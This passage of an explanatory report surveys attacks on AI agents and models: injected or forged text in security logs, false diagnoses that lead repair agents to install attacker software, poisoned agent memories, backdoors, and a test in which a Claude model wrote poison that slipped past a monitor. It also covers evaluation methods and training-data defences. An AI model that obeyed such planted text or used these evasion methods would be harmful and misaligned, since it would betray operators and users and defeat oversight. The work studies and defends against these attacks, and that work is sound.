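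This makes the first step of the proposal, choosing what to check, the most important. It makes sense to check a claim carefully before a payment or a medical recommendation, when a delay does little harm compared with a mistake. Even then, the evidence may not exist yet. People give most to disaster charities just after a disaster, before anyone has had time to investigate the new ones. An attacker can also plant false evidence where the checker will look for it.

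### Security logs that attackers help to write

A security log has to include the attacker's words, because they are often the evidence. If someone types a database command into a web form to steal records, an analyst recognises the attack by reading the command. Logs therefore keep what senders enter unchanged, so an attacker can put text meant to mislead the model in the same request as the attack.

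Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o-mini in 48 combinations of four attacks, three tasks and four set-ups, with 120 malicious log entries in each. Two of the attacks, plain orders and orders disguised as encoded text, almost always failed. Of the other two, one forged authority, for example with a tag naming the security administrator, and one forged structure by imitating the end of the log followed by a finished verdict of "benign".

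The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The first set-up had no defence. In the second, tags marked each field and the prompt described field contents as untrusted. The third added a keyword filter, and the fourth instead limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the success rates of the two attacks that worked.

| Attack and task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
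|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged authority, response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four attacks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

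The averages in the last row understate the danger because half of the attacks they cover hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose one that works. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the average falls from about 51% with no defence to 24% with fixed answers.

Summaries were the easiest target. Without a defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of them, but none of those summaries explicitly labelled the attack benign. They left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, so a second program scanning for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. A summary can be wrong in many ways, which makes it harder to check against the entry than a label that is either right or wrong.

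Adding defences did not always help. Forged authority led the model to label 15% of malicious entries as benign when the fields were tagged, but 33% when it also had to choose from fixed answers. With 120 entries per combination, the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. The fixed answers may have forced the model to decide in cases where it could otherwise have expressed doubt.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a simple program whose responses followed success rates from earlier research. It predicted that, with no defence, plain orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign. The real figure was 0%, apparently because developers had trained newer models against this attack, the best known. Across the 48 combinations, the simulated and real success rates correlated at only 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task. The study's own figures for GPT-4o-mini may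 likewise not hold for newer models.

### Repair agents that follow a false diagnosis

A wrong label can delay the response to a break-in, but a repair agent acting on false data can do more damage because it changes the system. Pasquini and colleagues worked out how an outsider with no account or inside knowledge could get such an agent to install unsafe software.

The attacker first explores the public website and finds requests that cause errors, since well-run systems record errors in detail. The attacker then puts a short text in these requests. It gives a plausible cause for the errors and proposes a harmful "repair". For instance, it might blame an outdated web server and recommend an upgrade from a source the attacker controls. Next, the attacker sends enough bad requests to set off an alarm, which in the experiments took more than 100 errors in a minute. The alarm starts the agent.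 It searches the logs for an explanation and finds the attacker's text, which fits the errors it is investigating.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three demonstration applications, with two kinds of agent, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. It succeeded somewhat less often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o, but still worked in 82% of trials when the more careful of the two agents ran on GPT-4.1. Among the three applications, the success rate was lowest, also at 82%, on a hotel-booking application that recorded only the web addresses of requests. The encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text.

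The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the explanation. An engineer reviewing the proposed repair would have seen correct details that an outsider was unlikely to know. Human approval may therefore offer less protection than it seems, especially if the reviewer reads only the agent's report.

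Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injected commands, three times each, on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. All of them failed, and in more than half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. Among detectors built to find injected commands, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the false diagnoses, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85%. These results fit Schlichtkrull's argument, though imperfectly, because a recommended repair is closer to an instruction than a false refund offer is. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defences concentrate on injection more than on poisoning.

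### Taking outsiders' text out of the logs

AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes text that outsiders can write from the telemetry before the agent sees it. During set-up, the operator sends the application many requests containing a unique marker string, then searches the telemetry for that marker. A language model writes a pattern for each kind of record that contained it. In operation, AIOpsShield matches each record against these patterns and replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name such as "User#12".

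The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one user caused a hundred errors without seeing what the user wrote. Human engineers can still read the original logs.

AIOpsShield stopped every attack when Pasquini and colleagues reran them. The agent completed 17 of 36 ordinary repair tasks with the defence and 18 without it, which is encouraging, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss in performance. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack, in which someone looks for a field that the set-up missed or a record that fits none of the patterns. The defence does not address false text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a poisoned manual. It also does not change the error counts, so an outsider can still set off alarms.

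The same defence would be harder to use for security logs. A repair agent rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but a security analyst often does. Replacing a malicious database command with "Request#7" would protect the model from the attacker's text but also hide the attack. As a compromise, a conventional program might examine the raw text and pass on only its findings, though the model would then depend on what that program can recognise.

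Another approach leaves the text in place but requires independent evidence before the agent acts on it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends comparing different kinds of telemetry and taking separate measurements. In the web-server example, a test connection would show whether the server's version had anything to do with the errors. An attacker would then have to falsify the measurement as well as the log.

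### Planting false memories

Many agents keep a memory of past work to use in later tasks. In a common design, the agent saves each request with its reasoning and answer. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves the closest records and follows them as worked examples. An attacker first has to get a false record into the memory, and the record then has to meet the same two conditions as a false document.

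In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker could write to the memory directly. They added a few records containing a trigger phrase and a harmful action. They used an optimisation program to choose a phrase that would place the embeddings of requests containing it close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. Requests with the trigger then retrieve the poisoned records, while other requests almost never do. The effect resembles a backdoor but doesn't require changing the model's parameters.

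In tests on agents for driving, question answering and health records, requests with the trigger retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time and led to the harmful result 63% of the time. The ratio suggests that a retrieved poisoned record changed the outcome in about three-quarters of cases. The paper's abstract gives a higher average success rate, above 80%. Less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The attacker needs access to the memory and a way to get the trigger into a later request, and few outsiders have both.

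*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data are now stored under patient B. The agent repeats the claim, looks up B, and saves the exchange as an example. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter notes, and the agent keeps making the substitution because it retrieves its own earlier answers as examples. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with answers based on B's records, so a doctor who asks for A's prescription may get B's.

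The agent produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and mishandled 76.8% of later questions about the victim. Most of the tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 57% when the attacker swapped patients to 99% when the attacker steered a shopping agent to a different product.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a busy system. Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack questions, each in several versions, with only 50 ordinary ones, so the attacker may have written more than half of the memory. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, success at swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but success in the other two tests of this kind stayed above 80%. The difference probably depends on whether ordinary questions resemble the victim's closely enough to displace the poisoned records from the results.

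Giving each user a separate memory would stop this attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Screening questions before saving them worked less well. When GPT-4o was told exactly what kind of substitution to look for, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions about patients, but with the same prompt it caught none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

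### Memories that outlast their source

An outsider may be able to poison an agent's memory without talking to the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's hidden instructions to its memory, and later recalled them on other websites. Giving each user a separate memory does not prevent this, because the victim's own agent writes the false entry.

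*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) studied this route with current models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave agents 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and put hostile text into a single tool result. Each task started with a fresh context, so the text could affect later tasks only through memory. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When a second model rewrote the hostile text to suit each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%.

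An attacker who plants one false entry in a model's memory gets a new chance to succeed with each later task. Suppose each task has a 20% chance of retrieving the entry, and the model then has a 10% chance of acting on it. The attack succeeds in only 2% of tasks, which would look like good resistance in a test of single tasks. Over 50 tasks, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if the tasks are independent.

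Saving text to memory can also turn an instruction into an apparent fact. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. If an agent obeys the email right away, it leaks one invoice. If the memory software extracts the "fact" that the user prefers to send copies there, the agent will retrieve it in later tasks as one of the user's preferences. By then there may be no command left for a detector to find and no sign that the preference came from a stranger's email.

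*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports this loss of origin in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Memory software often merges related entries to save space, and in these cases merging kept a claim but dropped the limits on what its source authorised the agent to do with it. Storing a label for the source's authority with each entry eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. This is a strong argument for keeping provenance with each memory, but a model assigns the labels while reading untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence them too.

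A false memory can also lead an agent to save more entries that reinforce it. If an agent retrieves the false preference and sends an invoice to the attacker, it may save a record of doing so, which then supports the same behaviour in later tasks. Deleting the first false memory may leave these later entries in place. To remove them all, the operator needs a record of which entries the agent wrote after reading the first one.

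## How these attacks are tested

Testing one task at a time can underestimate an attack. Other test choices can too, because results also depend heavily on what the testers count and whether the attacker can respond to the defence.

### What to measure

An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR means little unless the agent's utility is also reported. An extreme example comes from a contest run by TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, in which teams tried to remove backdoors from language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) includes a leaderboard from late 2024. The entry with the lowest remaining ASR, 40.5%, had also reduced the models' score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, to the 25% expected from guessing.

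TrojAI therefore ranked entries by a combined score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (exam score after / exam score before)

By this measure, the entry came sixth out of seven. The winner left an ASR of 66% but kept an exam score of 58%.

A backdoor test also needs near-miss triggers, which resemble the real trigger but should have no effect. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations when its backdoor was about to act. When the harmless examples contained nothing like the trigger, the classifiers did well even on the model's input layer, before the model had computed anything, probably because they were recognising the trigger's words. When the researchers added the trigger's last word to the harmless examples, classifiers on that layer did no better than chance, and only those on later layers still worked.

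Attack success rate (ASR) counts each answer as a success or a failure, so it misses partial shifts like those in Chen and colleagues' failed citation-chain attacks. Some of those shifts are probably due to chance, because attacks with hidden instructions hardly ever worked, yet 2.5% of the failed ones also showed a noticeable shift.

Even a utility score can miss when a system wrongly rejects good data, because ordinary tasks seldom contain anything that looks suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ASR of zero, for example, did not show that the model would reject the genuine assistant OpenClaw. A grid monitor that made the same mistake would discard unusual readings during a real fault, when the operator needs them most.

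### Training models on planted poison

The most direct test of training-data poisoning is to train one model on clean data and another on the same data with poison added, then compare them. TrojAI's test team did this with detectors of malicious PDF files:

1. They turned each file into 135 numbers, such as its page count, and trained a clean detector on about 20,000 files.
2. They worked out which numbers mattered most to the detector, picked between 3 and 30 of them, and chose a fixed value for each. These values were the trigger.
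3. They wrote the trigger into some of the harmless files, left the labels correct, and discarded any altered example that could not correspond to a real PDF.
4. They trained a new detector on the result and tested it on separate files with and without the trigger.

The third step keeps the test realistic, because an attack that needs an impossible file could not be carried out. In a similar test on network traffic, the team changed only the bytes that carry a message's content, so that the altered packets remained valid.

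Testers need more than one pair of models, because whether a backdoor forms can depend on the training settings. For one round of the programme, the team trained 209 language models with different learning rates, batch sizes, triggers and shares of poison. Testers should also train on the mixture of data a developer would use, because some poison, like the number lists written for Michael, may have no effect until it is mixed with clean data.

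The method requires so much training that it is limited to fairly small models. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas TrojAI did not cover.

### Placing false content in a simulated workplace

Input poisoning and instruction injection take fewer resources to test, because the testers change only what an already trained model reads. The best-known test environment is AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

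AgentDojo gives an agent tools for using simulated accounts, such as an inbox or a bank account. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The testers put the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as an email. When the agent has finished, a program checks the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The testers also run the same user tasks without the attacker's text to measure the agent's utility.

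The attackers in AgentDojo have harmful goals, so a model may resist because it recognises the harm, even if it cannot tell the attacker's text from the user's. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities by giving the attacker harmless goals. In one of its 100 scenarios, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a blood-pressure reading. The attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values. A model might be more careful with a bank transfer, so success rates from this test may overstate the risk of serious harm.

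Both tests check whether the agent takes an unwanted action. Tests of false evidence need to check something else, such as whether the agent's answer repeats the false claim.

### Finding backdoors in supplied models

TrojAI's main contests, run by NIST, tested the defenders. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 for organisations that buy or download models and never see the training data.

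For each round, the test team trained clean and poisoned models and released some of them, labeled as clean or poisoned. Research teams used these to build detectors, programs that estimate the probability that a model contains a backdoor. They sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on models the teams had never seen. NIST kept another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one poisoned model to learn from.

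NIST also had to change its scoring. It first used a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams learned to improve their scores by never giving a probability close to 0 or 1. It later switched to the measure that Gupta and Tembey used for role probes, which here is how often a poisoned model scores higher than a clean one.

In the April 2024 round on language models, the top four detectors all scored a perfect 1, but the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers ran the same detectors on only 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. An earlier follow-up on question-answering models, however, found a median drop of less than 0.05. Even so, the contest left out a useful kind of attack, because an attacker who can present the trigger many times does not need a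 backdoor that works every time.

According to the programme's final report, dated January 2026, the teams settled on two main ways of detecting backdoors: looking for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and searching for an input that acts as a trigger. The first worked less well as models grew, and the second needed much more computing power. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, because these shortcuts can act like triggers. No team could guarantee that it had removed a backdoor completely. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, although the contests did not include any of these models.

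### Missed evidence when nobody misleads the agent

If an intruder plants misleading log entries and a security agent's report then leaves out part of the break-in, the planted entries may not be the reason. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents investigate break-ins when nobody feeds them false data.

In one test, researchers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and hid the traces among normal activity. Attack records made up less than 0.07% of the 16.4 million log records. An agent starts with three leads, only one of which comes from the attack, then searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records. An action by the intruder counts as supported only if the records are enough to establish it. With complete logs, 70% of the supportable actions required at least two records. For example, one record may show that a numbered process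 created a file, and another may show which program had that number, so both are needed to identify the program that created the file.

The main comparison covered 11 models and 10 of the 56 attacks. On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could support, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. GPT-6 Astra had the best result. With complete logs, it retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions, compared with 16.4% from searching the supplied leads alone.

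A poisoning test on such an agent therefore has to compare the same actions with and without the attack. Otherwise, testers would blame the attack for omissions that occur anyway. Comparing only totals can also hide losses. Wang and colleagues removed the network logs and kept those from individual computers. Among actions that both sets of logs could support, the share with sufficient citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions that agents had documented with complete logs lost their support, and newly documented actions offset most of that loss. An attack that hid one crucial step could go unnoticed in such a total. Some of the turnover is probably ordinary variation between runs, so testers also need to repeat the clean run to measure that variation.

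### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 known attacks. Its attack success rate (ASR) on that list is 1%, but an attacker who discovers which one works will use it every time. Testing against a fixed list measures the average success of attacks written before the defence existed, but the operator needs to know the success rate of the best attack a determined person could find afterwards. These two figures differ most when developers have used the same known attacks to design or train the defence.

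Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this gap for 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks. For each defence, they adapted the automated attack they expected to work best and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12. Against two defences, as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of the adaptive ones. They checked the successes by hand because an attack can also fool the model that marks the answers.

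The most resistant of the four detection filters tested still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people because hundreds of them took part.

Later studies differ on the size of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with a low ASR on fixed attacks had an ASR of up to 50% under adaptive ones. The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, and the fixed one from 420 cases, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent, which checks an agent's actions against rules outside the model, cut the ASR from 25.8% to 4.2% on fixed attacks. An attack designed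 with knowledge of Progent achieved an ASR of only 2.6%. They tried only one such attack, written by hand, on a small model, so a stronger attacker might do better.

The most recent evidence comes from tests that Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026. Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in a large public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues instead had teams of AI agents write new attacks, share notes and learn from each failure. The table shows the share of the 100 scenarios in which these teams succeeded at least once.

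| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

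Gemini 4 Argon looked immune until an equally capable model attacked it. An attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can go out of date when a stronger attacker appears, even if the model hasn't changed. Google's products should resist attacks better than these figures suggest, because the researchers switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini models.

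### No successes, and many attempts

Chen and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 264 times without success. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)²⁶⁴. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)²⁶⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/264) ≈ 1.1%

The test therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

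Even 1.1% may be too low a limit, because the 264 attempts used only 44 questions, each under six attacks. If a model that resists one attack on a question tends to resist all six, the test is closer to 44 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 6.6%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

Small rates matter when an attacker can try again, as with the false memory that had a 2% chance of success per task. Over 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

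1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An attacker who succeeds on 1.1% of attempts has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A test with no successes in 264 attempts does not rule out that success rate.

Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures from Anthropic in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, so repeated attempts keep failing in the same ones. An attacker who learns from failures can instead raise the success rate. The best report of a defence therefore gives success rates for several numbers of attempts, because they cannot be reliably calculated from the single-attempt rate.

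When attackers learn from their attempts, a long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence that a defence works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the filter's leak rate, but that calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, and an attacker could still find a new method that succeeds every time.

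### From laboratory rates to real incidents

Laboratory tests usually start after the attacker has done some of the work. For a search agent, the chance that one user's question ends in harm is roughly

P(the false pages rank high enough) × ASR × P(the user acts on the answer)

Chen and colleagues set the first factor to 1 by placing the false pages at the top of the results. If an attacker's pages instead ranked that high for one question in 20, and half of all users followed the agent's advice, a citation chain with an ASR of 37% would harm 0.05 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.9%, of the users who ask. The ranking rate and the share of users who follow the advice are invented, and nobody seems to have good measurements of either. The harm would also be uneven, because a page that ranks highly for a popular question reaches everyone who asks that question.

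Tests also contain a far higher share of attacks than real data does. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a working security centre in which 0.01% of network alerts came from attacks. At that rate, a model that wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts produces about 100 false alarms for every alert from a real attack. The same model would look much better in a test with equal numbers of harmless and malicious alerts, where it would produce one false alarm for every 100 malicious alerts.

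Other conditions make real attacks more likely to succeed than tests suggest. Attackers can choose the weakest of many systems and keep trying for months. They also need only one success, while tests measure an average success rate.

Records of real incidents could settle some of this, but they are scarce. Reese and colleagues say that hidden-trigger backdoors had not appeared in real use by the time of their report. This is weak reassurance, since a good backdoor leaves no sign until someone uses it, and few organisations check for one. Still, the lack of known cases is a reason not to treat a 95% success rate in the laboratory as evidence that such attacks are common. Ship tracking has better records because ships broadcast their positions publicly, which let researchers count thousands of apparent spoofing episodes. Researchers can also survey the web to count the instructions that people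 have planted for AI agents, but they cannot tell how many agents followed them, because there is no public record of what agents read.

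## Defences applied to training data and training

Developers usually have to defend against poisoned training data without knowing whether anyone has attacked them. They can check where the data came from, discard examples that look wrong, limit each example's influence during training, and search the finished model for a backdoor.

### Signatures, hashes and records of origin

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives official advice on the origin of training data in *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA recommends keeping training data in a record that people can add to but not rewrite. Everyone who adds or revises data signs the change with a secret key, so others can check who made it. If the record fails this check when a training run begins, the developer should stop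 the run and audit the data.

The NSA recommends hash checks to defend against attackers who buy expired domains, and some dataset maintainers have already adopted them. Because Wikipedia's snapshots are predictable, it also suggests copying articles in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, so that a malicious edit has to survive longer to end up in a snapshot.

These measures fail if the data was already poisoned when someone signed or hashed it, if an attacker steals a key, or if the attacker works for the organisation. They also do little for text crawled from the open web, which, as NSA acknowledges, has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. For crawled data, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image's caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That test would stop an attacker with one domain, but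 it might not stop one with many, such as the Pravda network, which had 182. It would also discard accurate information that only one site publishes.

Organisations that use someone else's model usually cannot inspect its training data. The NSA advises them to ask the maker to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. This certification is weak assurance, because a maker who never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

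Two other recommendations fit the evidence badly. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. This reduces general damage, but 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor even in the model trained on the most clean text. NSA also says that gradual changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to be ordinary drift, and abrupt ones an attack. That may be true on average, but an operator who relied on it would miss an attacker who shifts a detector in small steps.

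### Examples that stand out

Outlier filters work only if poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. That difference may not be visible in the examples themselves, so two research teams in 2018 looked instead at how a trained model processed them.

In activation clustering, a method developed by Bryant Chen and colleagues, the defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, collects its activations for all examples with the same label, and divides them into two groups by similarity. If an attacker has added a trigger to records of attacks and labelled them "normal", the classifier identifies ordinary traffic by its usual features but the poisoned records by the trigger, so the two kinds tend to form separate groups. An unusually small group suggests poisoning, and the defender can inspect or discard it.

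Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry's method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations for one label vary most. The defender removes the examples furthest from the average in that direction and trains again on the rest. This works if the poison causes most of the variation. If poison shifts a fraction ε of the examples by a distance Δ, and the ordinary variance is σ², the variance in the direction of the shift becomes

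σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With σ = 1 and Δ = 10, poisoning 5% of the examples raises the variance from 1 to 5.75, which is easy to notice. Poisoning 0.00016% of them raises it by only 0.00016. That percentage is about the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model that learned a backdoor from 250 documents.

Both methods therefore suit classifiers that use a few labels and have a fairly large share of poison in their training data. Text for pretraining a language model has no labels to sort by. An attacker can also look for poison that produces activations similar to those of clean data.

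### Harmless text with harmful effects

Content filters look for harmful text instead of unusual examples. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues showed in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) that training data can pass such filters and still damage a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released that April, on answers that each rested on one false claim, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016.

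For each of 12 facts, they used a model to generate two versions of the training data, ordering it to assert the false claim for one and describing a world in which the claim was true for the other. They then removed these prompts, so both versions contained only ordinary questions and the false answers.

Such data can make a model misaligned, so that it gives harmful or otherwise worrying answers to unrelated questions. The version of the data written under orders caused more misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents internally as true. Misalignment and this conflict rose together across the facts, but a correlation over 12 facts cannot establish the cause.

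For seven of the facts, they ran two filters, the guard model Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o acting as a judge of harm, over 400 answers from each version. The table shows the share of answers each filter flagged.

| Training data | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (the most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
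| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

The filters worked as intended, since the false answers contained nothing harmful. But filtering out harmful text is not enough, because training on harmless text can still have harmful effects. Llama Guard's results on good advice also suggest that it flags text partly because of its topic, so a high detection rate on one kind of harmful data may not predict its detection rate on others.

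Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured how strongly each dataset activated directions inside the model associated with traits such as dishonesty. These measurements showed that the data was false but not which version would do more damage. Spectral signatures, a method for detecting poisoned data, require a minority of examples that stands out, and here every answer rested on the same false claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue instead that such detectors would not help because they look for a known trigger, but spectral signatures do not require knowledge of the trigger. The damage was easy to detect after training because it had no trigger and appeared in ordinary tests.

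Unlike that study, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) included an attacker. In a stress test at Anthropic, the researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. An outsider would rarely get to practise against the real monitor, which is also only one of Anthropic's defences. Filters that judge examples one at a time can also miss some poison, since the poison that Clarke and colleagues studied had little effect until they mixed it with clean data.

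Filtering can still make poisoning harder. In one case, screening caught about 90% of the poisoned jailbreaks submitted for a guard model's training. But it doesn't hinder an attacker who finds wording that always passes the filter.

### Means and medians

Robust training accepts that some poison will get through and tries to limit its effect. Suppose a monitor has ten readings of 10 and an attacker adds one of 120. The mean rises to

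(10 × 10 + 120) / 11 = 20

The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 10. A false reading of 1,200 would raise the mean to about 118 but leave the median at 10.

The median works as long as false readings are in the minority. Nine false readings of 120 would not move it, but eleven would raise it to 120. When honest readings vary, an attacker who controls a minority of the readings can shift the median, but only within the range of the honest ones. The median gives no protection when an attacker spoofs a sensor and supplies all its readings.

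One extreme example can have a large effect on ordinary training, as it can on a mean, because the algorithm averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples at each step. A developer can limit this effect by capping each example's contribution or by replacing the average with something closer to a median.

Doing this separately for each parameter is not enough in a large model, because small shifts add up. An attacker who shifts 10,000 parameters by 0.1 each moves the model a total distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Since 2016, researchers in robust statistics have found methods that limit this combined shift, and Tran, Li and Madry drew on them for their spectral signatures defence.

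A more basic difficulty is that rare examples are often genuine. The single reading of 120 may be the surge that the monitor is meant to detect. A language model also learns many facts from a small number of documents, so a training method that ignored anything found in only 250 documents would block some backdoors but also deprive the model of much of its knowledge.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

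Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee in 2020. The defender uses a fixed rule to divide the training set into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each part, and has the sub-models vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 170 of 250 sub-models label a network event "attack" and the other 80 label it "normal". In the worst case, each poisoned example changes one "attack" vote to "normal", which narrows the gap by two votes.

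| Poisoned examples added | Worst-case votes for "attack" | Worst-case votes for "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 80 |
| 44 | 126 | 124 |
| 45 | 125 | 125 |
| 46 | 124 | 126 |

The vote therefore comes with a certificate, a proof that up to 44 added examples cannot change this output, whatever they contain. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the certificate covers

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

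added examples, rounded down.

The certificate also covers deletions, because removing an example affects only the part that contained it. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to poisoning by deletion. Content filters cannot detect it, because they can inspect only the examples that remain. Editing an existing example can count as two of the 44 changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may go into another.

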